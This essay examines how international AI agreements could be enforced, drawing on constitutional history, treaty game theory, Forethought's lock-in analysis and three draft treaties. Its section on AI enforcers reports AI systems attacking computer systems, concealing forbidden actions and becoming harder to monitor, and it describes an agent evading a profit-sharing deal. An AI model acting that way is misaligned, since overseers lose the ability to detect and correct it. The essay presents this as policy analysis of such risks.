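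Hardin's account works best when everyone gains from following the same rule. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast considered rulers who would gain by breaking it. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and loses power only if both resist. Suppose that a group loses 1 unit by resisting, and that the ruler takes 3 units from the second group. If the second group resists alone, it fails and loses 4 units instead of 3. The first group has lost nothing, and would lose 1 unit by helping the second. If this happens only once, neither group resists and the ruler keeps the 3 units.

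If the ruler will be in power for years, the first group has to consider that it could be the next target. It may give up 1 unit now so that the second group will help it later. But the two groups must agree on what counts as a violation. If one sees theft where the other sees a lawful tax, they won't act together. A written constitution can settle this in advance, so that each group knows when the other will resist. Weingast's main example was England in the 1680s. The Tories stood by while the Crown attacked their rivals, the Whigs, but when James II turned on the Tories too, both parties joined to remove him and wrote down what later kings were forbidden to do.

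An AI treaty held together in this way needs precise rules, such as a duty to report models above a certain size, so members don't have to argue about whether somebody has broken one. Weingast's account also assumes that members can still win if they resist together.

### Borrowing after 1688

Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North had already used the same period to argue that limits on a ruler's power can make the ruler stronger. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law 2005) retells their 1989 argument. Seventeenth-century English kings could break any promise they made, and often did. Charles I seized bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. Lenders therefore charged kings higher interest than they charged wealthy subjects. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, only Parliament could authorise taxes, many of its members came from the classes that lent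 the money, and the Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

Later historians have disputed how much of this the new constitution caused. Gregory Clark (1996) examined returns on land and private loans from 1540 to 1800 and found no sign that investors felt safer after 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) showed that the government's interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades, partly because of wars. David Stasavage (2007) found that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs were in power, since many lenders were Whigs. Parliament's control of money probably helped, but the effect took decades, and it seems to have worked mainly when the people who controlled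 Parliament wanted the debts paid.

Law adds that the revolution moved the power to break promises from the Crown to Parliament. Since Parliament can repeal any of its own laws, he thought in 2005 that British courts would accept a law taking Britain out of the European Union, even after decades of membership. Parliament later passed such a law, and Britain left in 2020.

North and Weingast regarded the arrangement after 1688 as self-enforcing because the Crown had to go back to Parliament for money in every war, and Parliament could remove a king who cheated. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, examines whether AI companies face similar constraints. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, they should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the company writes, interprets and enforces that document, and can rewrite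 it whenever it likes. The essay compares this arrangement with the tolerant policies of Frederick the Great of Prussia, which did not bind his successors.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes, as a first step, an outside board of five to seven people who could delay any release by 90 days. A company afraid of falling behind could promise to accept such a board once its rivals did. The essay also suggests that credible limits might benefit a company by attracting researchers and trust, as limits on English kings helped them borrow. That benefit lasts only while the company needs people who can refuse to work for it. English kings always needed another loan, but a developer could stop needing researchers if its AI did their work.

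### When keeping a promise pays

Game theorists have a simple condition for when two parties that need each other will both keep an agreement. Suppose that two powers decide every year whether to keep a treaty or break it. Four numbers describe how much a power values each result in a given year:

- *T*, the temptation, is what it gets by breaking the treaty while the other keeps it.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets when both keep it.
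- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both break it.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what it gets by keeping the treaty while the other breaks it.

*T* is the largest, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. Each power also has a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, which is the value today of one unit it expects next year. A government that cares only about its own time in office and has a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year has a δ of at most 0.9.

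Suppose each power keeps the treaty until the other breaks it, and then never cooperates again. Keeping the treaty is worth *R* every year, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth *T* once and *P* in every later year, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). The first amount is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the treaty can hold when δ is at least 2/4, or 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.9 gets 30 units by keeping the treaty and 14 by breaking it. If AI raises *T* to 100, δ must be at least 97/99, or about 0.98. The same government still gets 30 units by keeping the treaty but now gets 109 by breaking it.

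The condition shows only that cooperation is possible. Both powers could also break the treaty every year because each expects the other to. A government that fears for its survival may also care very little about next year. North and Weingast noted that the threat of losing future loans did not always stop kings from defaulting, especially when their regimes were in danger.

More frequent inspections can help if a cheat's gains build up gradually. Suppose inspectors detect any breach within a month instead of a year. All the payoffs per period shrink in the same proportion, to a twelfth, so the required δ per period is still 0.98. But a δ of 0.9 per year is equivalent to 0.991 per month, which is enough. Inspections every two months would also be enough, but quarterly ones would not.

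None of this works if a single breach wins permanently. The loser can no longer impose the punishment, *P*, so the winner gets *T* every year instead of *R*. A party that expects to win this way prefers to break the treaty however much it cares about the future. At a δ of 0.9 and a *T* of 100, permanent victory is worth 1,000 units, against 30 for keeping the treaty, and the gap widens as the party becomes more patient and δ rises.

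A real attempt at domination might fail, though. If it succeeds with probability *q* and failure leaves the attacker with *P* for ever, the attacker does better to keep the treaty as long as *q* is below (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*). When *T* is 100, this threshold is about 2 per cent, so even a small chance of success can make an attack worthwhile.

The limit depends heavily on how much more a power wants than it already has. In Forethought's earlier example, a power assured of half the resources would gamble on taking them all only if its chance of success was above about 92 per cent, or 85 per cent if defeat was less ruinous. So an agreement is safer when each party has a lot to lose, would probably fail if it tried to take everything, and would suffer badly if it failed.

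### Keeping a breach from paying

Forethought's paper on early deals between great powers considers several ways to make the parties keep an agreement. In the first, the two powers agree on a balance of resources and capabilities and grow in step. If one starts to grow too fast, the other retaliates on a similar scale. Each power then faces many small temptations to break the agreement instead of one enormous one. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future.

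Arms control treaties have similarly relied on satellites and inspectors to reveal violations. Just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left both sides open to retaliation, two AI powers might each keep a means of disabling the other's systems. But AI capabilities are harder to monitor than missiles, because two countries could have the same number of chips while one had secretly found a training method that made its chips ten times as useful. Forethought accepts that a power might quietly build up what it needed to break away.

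A second approach is to have AI respond to breaches. After one side has won, retaliation may do the loser no good, so the winner has little reason to fear it. The Soviet Union addressed this problem with a system nicknamed "Dead Hand", meant to make a nuclear counterstrike possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. AI systems could make the threat less crude by answering small breaches with small penalties. A government could also give an AI control over something the government values, with instructions to damage it if the government breaks the deal.

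Each side would then have to confirm that the other's system works as described, which raises the inspection problem again. The owner might have a hidden off switch, or a second set of systems outside the arrangement. Automatic retaliation also makes false alarms more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. A device built to remove human hesitation might have passed the warning on.

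AI could also help a party evade its promises. Suppose two developers agree to share their profits, and one tells its AI agent to do whatever benefits that developer's shareholders. The agent might earn money through a separate business and pay the shareholders directly, leaving the developer with no profits to share. To prevent this, both developers would have to require all their AI agents to follow the agreement, and let a neutral inspector check how the agents were trained.

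The two powers could instead build an enforcer together, such as an AI-controlled military force strong enough to deter either of them. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have ruled everyone else. Forethought thinks jointly designed AI might be tamper-proof and easy for both sides to verify. But a force able to defeat either power would have a decisive strategic advantage, so a mistake in its design could produce the outcome the treaty was meant to prevent. An enforcer that could only cut power to large data centres would be much less dangerous, though a country could escape it by building data centres in secret.

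Finally, the parties can merge some of their institutions so that neither can easily do without the other. Members of the European Union gave up separate trade policies, and many gave up their own currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), whom Forethought cites, propose that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. Joint development comes closest to the English settlement, because each party still needs something the other controls. The merger has to include the AI itself, since a country with its own AGI might soon manage without foreign goods or money. If each power holds only part of every advanced model, neither can run one alone, though one of them could still seize the other's part or train a replacement.

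Forethought's paper is tentatively optimistic that such a deal could work, partly because the parties could combine several methods. It also warns that political leaders may find the most promising methods too strange to rely on. Merging and inspection have been tried, and they leave people able to correct an error. Automatic retaliation and AI armies depend much more on machines doing exactly what their designers intended.

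### Institutions that might never wear out

If those machines did work, they might keep working for a very long time. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't claim that anyone is likely to do so.

An institution would first have to preserve its goal. Written texts record too little for this. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. An AI system could store a detailed understanding of what the founders wanted and apply it to new cases. Keeping several copies would protect this record from corruption. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote among them has about a 0.03 per cent chance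 of being wrong there, and with five copies the chance is about 0.001 per cent. Keeping copies in many places would also let the record survive any local disaster.

The institution would then need AI systems that kept pursuing the goal as they learned new things. It could restart them often from a tested state, have fresh copies check the more experienced ones, and put hard questions to several copies at once. If some argument repeatedly turned the systems away from the goal, the institution could keep them from encountering it. In the extreme case, the institution could stop all philosophical and technological progress and survive for millions of years on an unchanging Earth.

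Finally, the institution would need to defend itself. Forethought's researchers assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. They list four things that have brought down governments and explain why each might stop mattering.

| Source of instability | Past example | Why it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
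| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the course of the Soviet Union and communist China | AI systems do not age, and copies can replace any that fail |
| New technologies and ways of life | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped to spread Protestantism | A dominant power could adopt any useful invention without giving way to people with other values |
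| Rebellion | Soldiers launched coups or let them happen | Loyal AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, and watch everyone else |

The first entry depends on a political decision to unite, because AGI would not by itself remove foreign rivals. The researchers also cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests ageing matters less than it seems. The last entry is the most important for an AI settlement. Weingast's citizens can remove a ruler because the ruler needs them, or at least cannot watch and overpower all of them. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour, and prices have tended to fall, so a rich institution could eventually afford an AI guard for every person.

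Forethought's researchers are fairly sure that an institution could preserve its goals as information and defend itself, but less sure that it could make AI share those goals and keep them. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These estimates are guesses, but the short lives of past constitutions are not much evidence against them, because those constitutions mostly ended for reasons listed in the table.

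Lock-in can happen gradually. A group might first make its rule safe for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and settle its values along the way. It could also build an institution to resist every kind of change except, say, a democratic vote or the results of moral reflection. That would suit drafters who want to protect only the means of revision, but they would have to define a fair vote well enough that nobody ever needed to revolt against a rigged one.

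### What perfect enforcement would cost

People have often corrected a bad constitution by not enforcing it. The American constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. In February 1851 a crowd in Boston rescued one of them, Shadrach Minkins, from a federal courtroom, and he reached Canada. Prosecutors charged several of the rescuers, but juries convicted none. In 1923, ten years before Prohibition ended, New York repealed its own law enforcing it and left the job to federal agents.

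Revolt has worked too, especially when soldiers and police refused to stop it. East Germany's constitution gave the Communist party the leading role in the state, and no election could change that. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The government had brought in many armed men, but they let the march pass. Parliament removed the party's leading role from the constitution on 1 December.

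Refusal has also protected injustice. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race, yet officials in the South kept most Black citizens there from voting for much of the next century. An AI system that applied the constitution exactly as written would have enforced the Fifteenth Amendment, but it would also have sent Minkins back to slavery. People who want perfect enforcement therefore have to be confident that the rules are good, and drafters of an AI settlement can be that confident about very few rules.

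The legal scholar Oren Perez argues in Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022) that a government can commit its successors by building things as well as by passing laws, since a speed bump is harder to remove than a speed limit. Computer code can make commitments even harder to escape. On the website stickK, people pledge money that they lose if they miss a goal, but they or a referee report the result. Perez imagines a stricter version in which sensors check the result and code takes the money, with no way to cancel. He warns that such code weakens the courts, parliaments and civil disobedience that people use to resist bad rules. He wants drafters to deliberate more carefully before using it and to include a way of breaking the commitment. Law similarly argues that governments can bind themselves far more tightly than they need to in order to be believed.

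Drafters have to choose who can use the release. If one party can use it alone, a party that wants to cheat will use it. If it needs everyone's consent, that party can block its use and keep a bad rule in force. Nine states might let any seven of them suspend automatic enforcement, and require people rather than AI agents to cast the votes. Automatic enforcement could also be limited to acts that would leave the other members unable to respond, such as one member taking control of another's AI systems. People would handle late payments, disputed inspections and unclear definitions, where leniency and changes of mind do less harm.

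### How reliable AI enforcers are now

In late 2026, no developer could promise the kind of enforcer these proposals require. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release and tracks how easily monitors, often AI models themselves, can catch a system misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. One recent failure happened during the institute's own testing.

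One reason for the decline is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this concern at Anthropic, where researchers are trying to read models' internal activity directly. It also reports that AI systems, including Anthropic's own, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. An AI enforcer that behaved like this could break the treaty it was supposed to enforce and hide the evidence.

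Training a model to behave well does not solve the problem either, because good behaviour learned in one setting often carries over poorly to others. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. The model then did better on that test but no better on separate audits, so the training had made its faults harder to detect without removing most of them. Teaching the model through documents about its principles and stories of AI behaving admirably carried over better. An enforcer's most important task would be to respond to a real attempt at domination, which nobody can rehearse in full, so two governments could watch it pass every test they had designed and still not know how it would respond.

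Forethought's researchers would reply that a lasting institution needs only a simpler kind of alignment. Its AI would not have to be smarter than people or keep up with rival systems, so its builders could take their time and choose designs that are easy to inspect. This is a fair point about what may one day be possible, but it assumes that the institution already dominates the world and can forbid competition. Rival powers negotiating a treaty would still be competing, so they would be under pressure to use their most capable systems, whether or not they understood them.

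Adding more safeguards may help less than it seems. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that people can normally supervise an agency or central bank because they are roughly as capable as those who run it. If an AI authority were far more capable than the people it governed, they might be unable to judge its work, hold it to account or decide when to shut it down. These checks would then fail together, because they all depend on people understanding what the AI is doing.

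For now, AI is better suited to watching for breaches than to punishing them. It can compare satellite images, electricity use and chip records, and inspectors can check its reports before any government acts. If each party uses a monitor that it trained separately, a fault in one is less likely to mislead them all. Drafters could let the parties give these systems more authority after seeing how they handle real disputes, but should require every party to agree before any AI gets the power to punish a government by itself.

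## Three draft AI agreements tested against the same events

No government has signed an AI settlement with terms detailed enough to test, but researchers have published drafts. One would halt development of the most capable AI until people know how to build it safely. Another would have a group of countries led by the United States build AGI together. A third, more modest draft would limit training for five years while the parties work out when to relax the limit.

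### A halt that two powers control

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

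The draft's main tool is a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Anyone using more than 10^22 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods.

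An Executive Council governs the agreement by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General of a technical body, which can change the limits and definitions unless a Council member vetoes the change. Amendments to the articles take effect as soon as the whole Council agrees. Other parties receive an explanation of each amendment and can suggest their own, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues comment that amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but their text requires only the Council's agreement. If 150 countries joined and the Council still had two members, those two could rewrite the agreement against the wishes of the other 148. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but it cannot change anything.

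The agreement has no end date. A party may leave on 12 months' notice, on the same grounds as under the NPT, but during that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it leaves, the remaining parties may sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader doubted that any superpower would accept such terms. A member of the MIRI team replied that the team had no special expertise in withdrawal clauses and that these might well change in negotiation, but that leaving would not look attractive because countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. This is a good answer for most countries but a poor one for the United States and China, because nobody could safely take chips away from a nuclear power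 that had decided to keep them.

Scher and colleagues defend the unlimited duration partly by saying that treaties commonly lack expiry dates. This is wrong about treaties in general, since the typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has a fixed term. The claim fits bans on whole classes of weapons better, as the conventions on chemical and biological weapons are both unlimited. Treaties that cap the number of weapons rivals may hold have often had fixed terms, as START I and New START did, though the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not. The MIRI draft contains both a ban and numerical caps, and the precedents support an unlimited term for the ban much better than for the caps.

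### A project that the United States leads

*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) gives a table of proposals for "Intelsat for AGI" and then a plain-English draft treaty. The table and the draft differ on how members would amend the treaty.

The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States holds 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders together hold 15 per cent. The project reserves 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission. It sells the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

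Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals share in the profits but have no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need two thirds. The United States seems to be 14.7 percentage points short of that, and would need almost all of the other founders' votes.

But the American share of the votes depends on who buys the 23 per cent, because shares held by companies carry no votes. If countries buy all of it, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes. If companies buy all of it, only 77 of the 100 points carry votes, and the United States has 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent. It could then amend the treaty by itself. It reaches the two thirds it needs once companies hold 22 of the 23 points, which leaves 78 points with votes.

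Unsold shares presumably carry no votes, so the United States would also have 52 of 77 votes before the first sale, and could rewrite the voting rules before anyone else bought in. MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so non-members might have no votes for their part of the reserved 10 per cent, which would raise the US share further. The last column shows the extreme case, in which none of that 10 per cent carries votes.

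| Who holds the 23 per cent | US share if the reserved 10 per cent carries votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies hold all of it, or nobody has bought any | 67.5% | 77.6% |

MacAskill's table of proposals includes a safeguard against this. Major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would always have to persuade five of the other eight. Forethought's accompanying draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. Restoring it would solve the problem if removing it required an equally strong vote. The drafters could instead require two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes. The American share would then stay at 52 per cent, but if companies held the full 23 per cent, an amendment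 would need 87 per cent of the remaining votes.

The board has a similar oddity, in that a founding country could be left without a seat. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment get one. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent by the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well short of that threshold.

MacAskill calls his draft agreement interim. The parties must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. Choosing that committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably pick its members and influence when the five years begin. The draft sets a deadline but, unlike the original Intelsat agreement, has no timetable for talks and no fallback if they fail. It also has no withdrawal clause, so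 the Vienna Convention's default rule would probably make it hard to leave lawfully.

MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and has become more hesitant about the project since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment and that AI's improvements to its own software will be fairly modest. Both would weaken the case for putting so much power in one organisation.

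### A five-year limit with conditions to follow

Finke asks when the parties to a limit on AI should relax it. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computation used in training, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. He then judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy. The condition should track the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer, or when somebody tries to keep the limit in place for no good reason.
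2. Sovereignty. Governments will change their minds about AI quickly, and one that sees no lawful way out is more likely to cheat.
3. Verifiability. Every party should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent. Governments will trust a device more if it has worked in earlier treaties.

His grades show how badly these criteria conflict.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
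|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties specify the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

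Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope, gets a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one of Finke's examples, researchers invited people to break a model's safeguards, and after 3,000 hours nobody had got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When they opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limit too soon. The parties could ask a council of experts whether ending the limit would make human extinction more likely, but governments might weigh that risk differently against others, such as mass unemployment.

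Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions later. A new organisation would spend five years proposing conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

If the parties agree on nothing, the limit lapses, so a government that wants to race only has to keep refusing. Even if each of the 33 parties independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting the conditions, all of them would accept only about half the time. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. That would help, but a review clause that left the limit in force would be safer. By Finke's own grading, a fixed date is one of the least accurate reasons to relax a limit.

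Finke based the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could leave before an outsider caught up. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre allows 12 months. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

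Four months may still be too long. If a member noticed an outsider's building work two months late, it would still be bound for two months after the outsider finished. The four-month figure also assumes a high limit, roughly what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Under MIRI's much lower limit, an outsider with 1,000 H100s running at full speed could finish a run in about 12 days, and might not need to build anything.

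### Four events

The table shows what each draft provides when one party gains a decisive lead, when a limit on computation becomes obsolete, when informed moral opinion shifts, and when somebody declares an emergency.

| Event | Draft | Clause that applies | Who decides, and how fast | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | MIRI | Inspections, dispute procedure, protective actions | Council by consensus, within days; any party may use force alone | A judge that the suspect cannot veto |
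| | MacAskill | Two-thirds vote on major decisions | Possibly the United States alone; no timetable | The founders' consent and the physical safeguards |
| | Finke | Withdrawal or expiry | The leader, in four months or at the end of the term | Any way to restrain the leader |
| Obsolete limit | MIRI | Changes by the technical body | Director-General at once, for 30 days; then the Council | A way to keep a stricter limit if one power objects |
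| | MacAskill | The project may vary the threshold | The United States, by simple majority, at once | Independent review |
| | Finke | Conditions for raising the limit | All parties, after about five years | A way to lower the limit |
| Moral shift | MIRI | Amendment; review every three years | Council by consensus; no deadline | Votes for other parties; agreed conditions for ending the halt |
| | MacAskill | Definitive arrangements | Not specified; within five years of AGI or by 2045 | A procedure and a fallback |
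| | Finke | Negotiation of conditions | All parties, after five years | Moral questions other than safety |
| Emergency | MIRI | Pauses in training; protective actions | Technical body or any single party, at once | A neutral body to declare the emergency; a deadline for review |
| | MacAskill | None; ordinary voting | The United States, at once | Limits on emergency power; a rule for restarting |
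| | Finke | None, except withdrawal | Any party, in four months | Any joint response |

### One party pulls ahead

Suppose Chinese intelligence suspects that the United States is secretly training a model far above MIRI's limit. China can demand an explanation, which the United States must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. China can then ask for an inspection, and the site must open within 24 hours of the Council's order. But the Council, whose only two members are the United States and China, needs consensus to order an inspection or find a violation, so either country can block a case against itself. The procedure can therefore check every country except the two most likely to gain a decisive lead. Barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser as the only judge, so the Council would also need more members or an independent panel.

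If the procedure fails, any party may take "protective actions" on its own, from cyberattacks to air strikes, and the others promise not to retaliate. The threat might deter a government that is still catching up or only slightly ahead, but nobody can carry it out against one with a decisive lead.

A country outside the agreement might also pull ahead while the members hold back. MIRI replies that the members would control the chip supply. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out. This is convincing for the first few years, if the countries in that supply chain join. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the advantage, but expects this would take many years for a country with few chips.

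MacAskill's project would deliberately create a leader and then try to restrain it. He proposes switches that would let the leaders of the founding countries shut down the project's data centres. He would also encrypt the models and split the key, perhaps using Shamir's Secret Sharing. If the key were split into nine pieces, any six could rebuild it, while five would reveal nothing about it. Neither safeguard is in the draft treaty. Splitting the key protects a stored model better than one in use, because somebody has to decrypt a model to run it. MacAskill thinks the United States might plausibly refuse the switches, and suggests letting each founding country destroy only its own chips. If the United States owned half the chips, it would still have that half after the other countries destroyed theirs.

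Under Finke's agreement, the country leading in AI can simply leave. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that signatories comply mainly to protect their reputations. As he says, reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain.

### A limit goes out of date

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and says the recent trend looks faster. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now could achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. After a little over four years, developers could match today's largest permitted model with 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody monitors them.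 The draft's restrictions on research should slow this down, but nobody knows by how much.

One reader objected that MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters was needlessly strict, because 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. MIRI answered that it was guarding against much smaller runs. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 730 days at full speed. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Its researchers also say they are not attached to these particular numbers.

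The Director-General could lower the limit at once after a sudden breakthrough. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either power could restore the old limit by doing nothing. MIRI's *Summary* matches the draft, but MIRI's reply about outsiders says the change lasts 30 days "unless the Council objects", which might let the Council end it sooner. A real treaty would have to settle which rule applies, and a temporary period of a year would make stalling less useful.

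MacAskill's limit is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and applies to training outside the project. The project can change the limit. Since this is not a major decision, the United States could change it alone within a day. That is fast enough, but it would let the United States decide how large a model its partners may train. The members could let a simple majority change the limit for 30 days and require the founders' consent after that.

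Finke recognises that a cap on computation would not stop progress, but he sets conditions only for raising the cap and recommends no way to tighten it. After five years of threefold annual improvement, a run at the cap would be as useful as one 243 times larger had been at the start.

### Moral opinion changes

Suppose that by 2035 most people who have studied the question believe some AI systems can suffer, and they want international rules on how to treat them. Under MIRI's draft, the parties could raise this at a review conference and recommend an amendment, though the Council could ignore the recommendation. But the agreement's narrow purpose leaves more room for moral change, because it says little about how to treat AI and countries could still pass their own laws.

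MIRI's draft raises the moral question of when to end the halt, because a longer halt reduces some risks but delays whatever good advanced AI could do. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending it that are not in the draft's articles, including a safety field with years of proven success, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a global AI project under international monitoring.

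Supporters of a rival proposal, Plan A, have criticised the draft for lacking an exit plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Its supporters argue that banning research would also slow safety work, some of which needs more capable models. One of them reported that agreements like MIRI's often broke down in war games. Defenders of the draft answered that people who know more should decide when to resume, and that the Council could approve development once researchers had made a credible case that it was safe.

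The defenders are right that nobody can yet write good conditions for ending the halt. But the Council's consensus rule lets either power prolong the halt indefinitely, for any reason, and the other can lawfully end its own obligations only by withdrawing and surrendering its chips. The drafters could at least require the Council to publish proposed conditions by the first review conference, and to explain at each later one why the halt should continue.

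MacAskill's deadline for definitive arrangements is the best opportunity for moral revision in the three drafts, because everything is open at once. The result would depend on whose opinions counted. MacAskill concedes that his small group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to share control at all. Half of the reserved 10 per cent is divided equally among countries, which gives each of 190 countries about 0.03 per cent. Populous countries get somewhat more from the other half.

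The parties to Finke's agreement would have to negotiate after five years, but mainly about danger. They could discuss the treatment of AI systems or the division of benefits if they all agreed to. A party that cared deeply about either issue could also delay the safety conditions until the others accepted its demands.

### Somebody declares an emergency

Imagine that an AI-driven attack shuts down hospitals in several countries, and one government blames a secret laboratory abroad that it believes is building superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, a party should normally try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council before it uses force. The draft makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" but names no one to decide whether one exists, so in practice the government that wants to attack would decide. That government must publish its targets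 and its conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, with no deadline, and a Council member could veto any criticism of itself.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against such a threat anyway, and that written rules make misuse less likely. This is reasonable, and the draft forbids annexing territory or trying to change a government. But those rules would restrain an attacker more if a body it didn't control had to review the evidence within, say, a week.

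The draft's emergency power is also much safer. The technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of them, until it judges that they can safely continue. This stops a dangerous activity without giving anyone control of another country's systems. The weak point is the veto, which might let the country doing the training overrule the pause. Nothing prevents the United States and China from amending the agreement during the emergency, either.

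MacAskill's draft treaty has no emergency clause, so the United States could direct the project's response by simple majority. If the project had the switches listed in his table, the founders might be able to stop it, but he does not say whether one leader could act alone or who could turn the data centres back on.

Under Finke's agreement, a frightened government could give notice and leave four months later. That is far too slow to help the hospitals, and the government could then train larger models than before.
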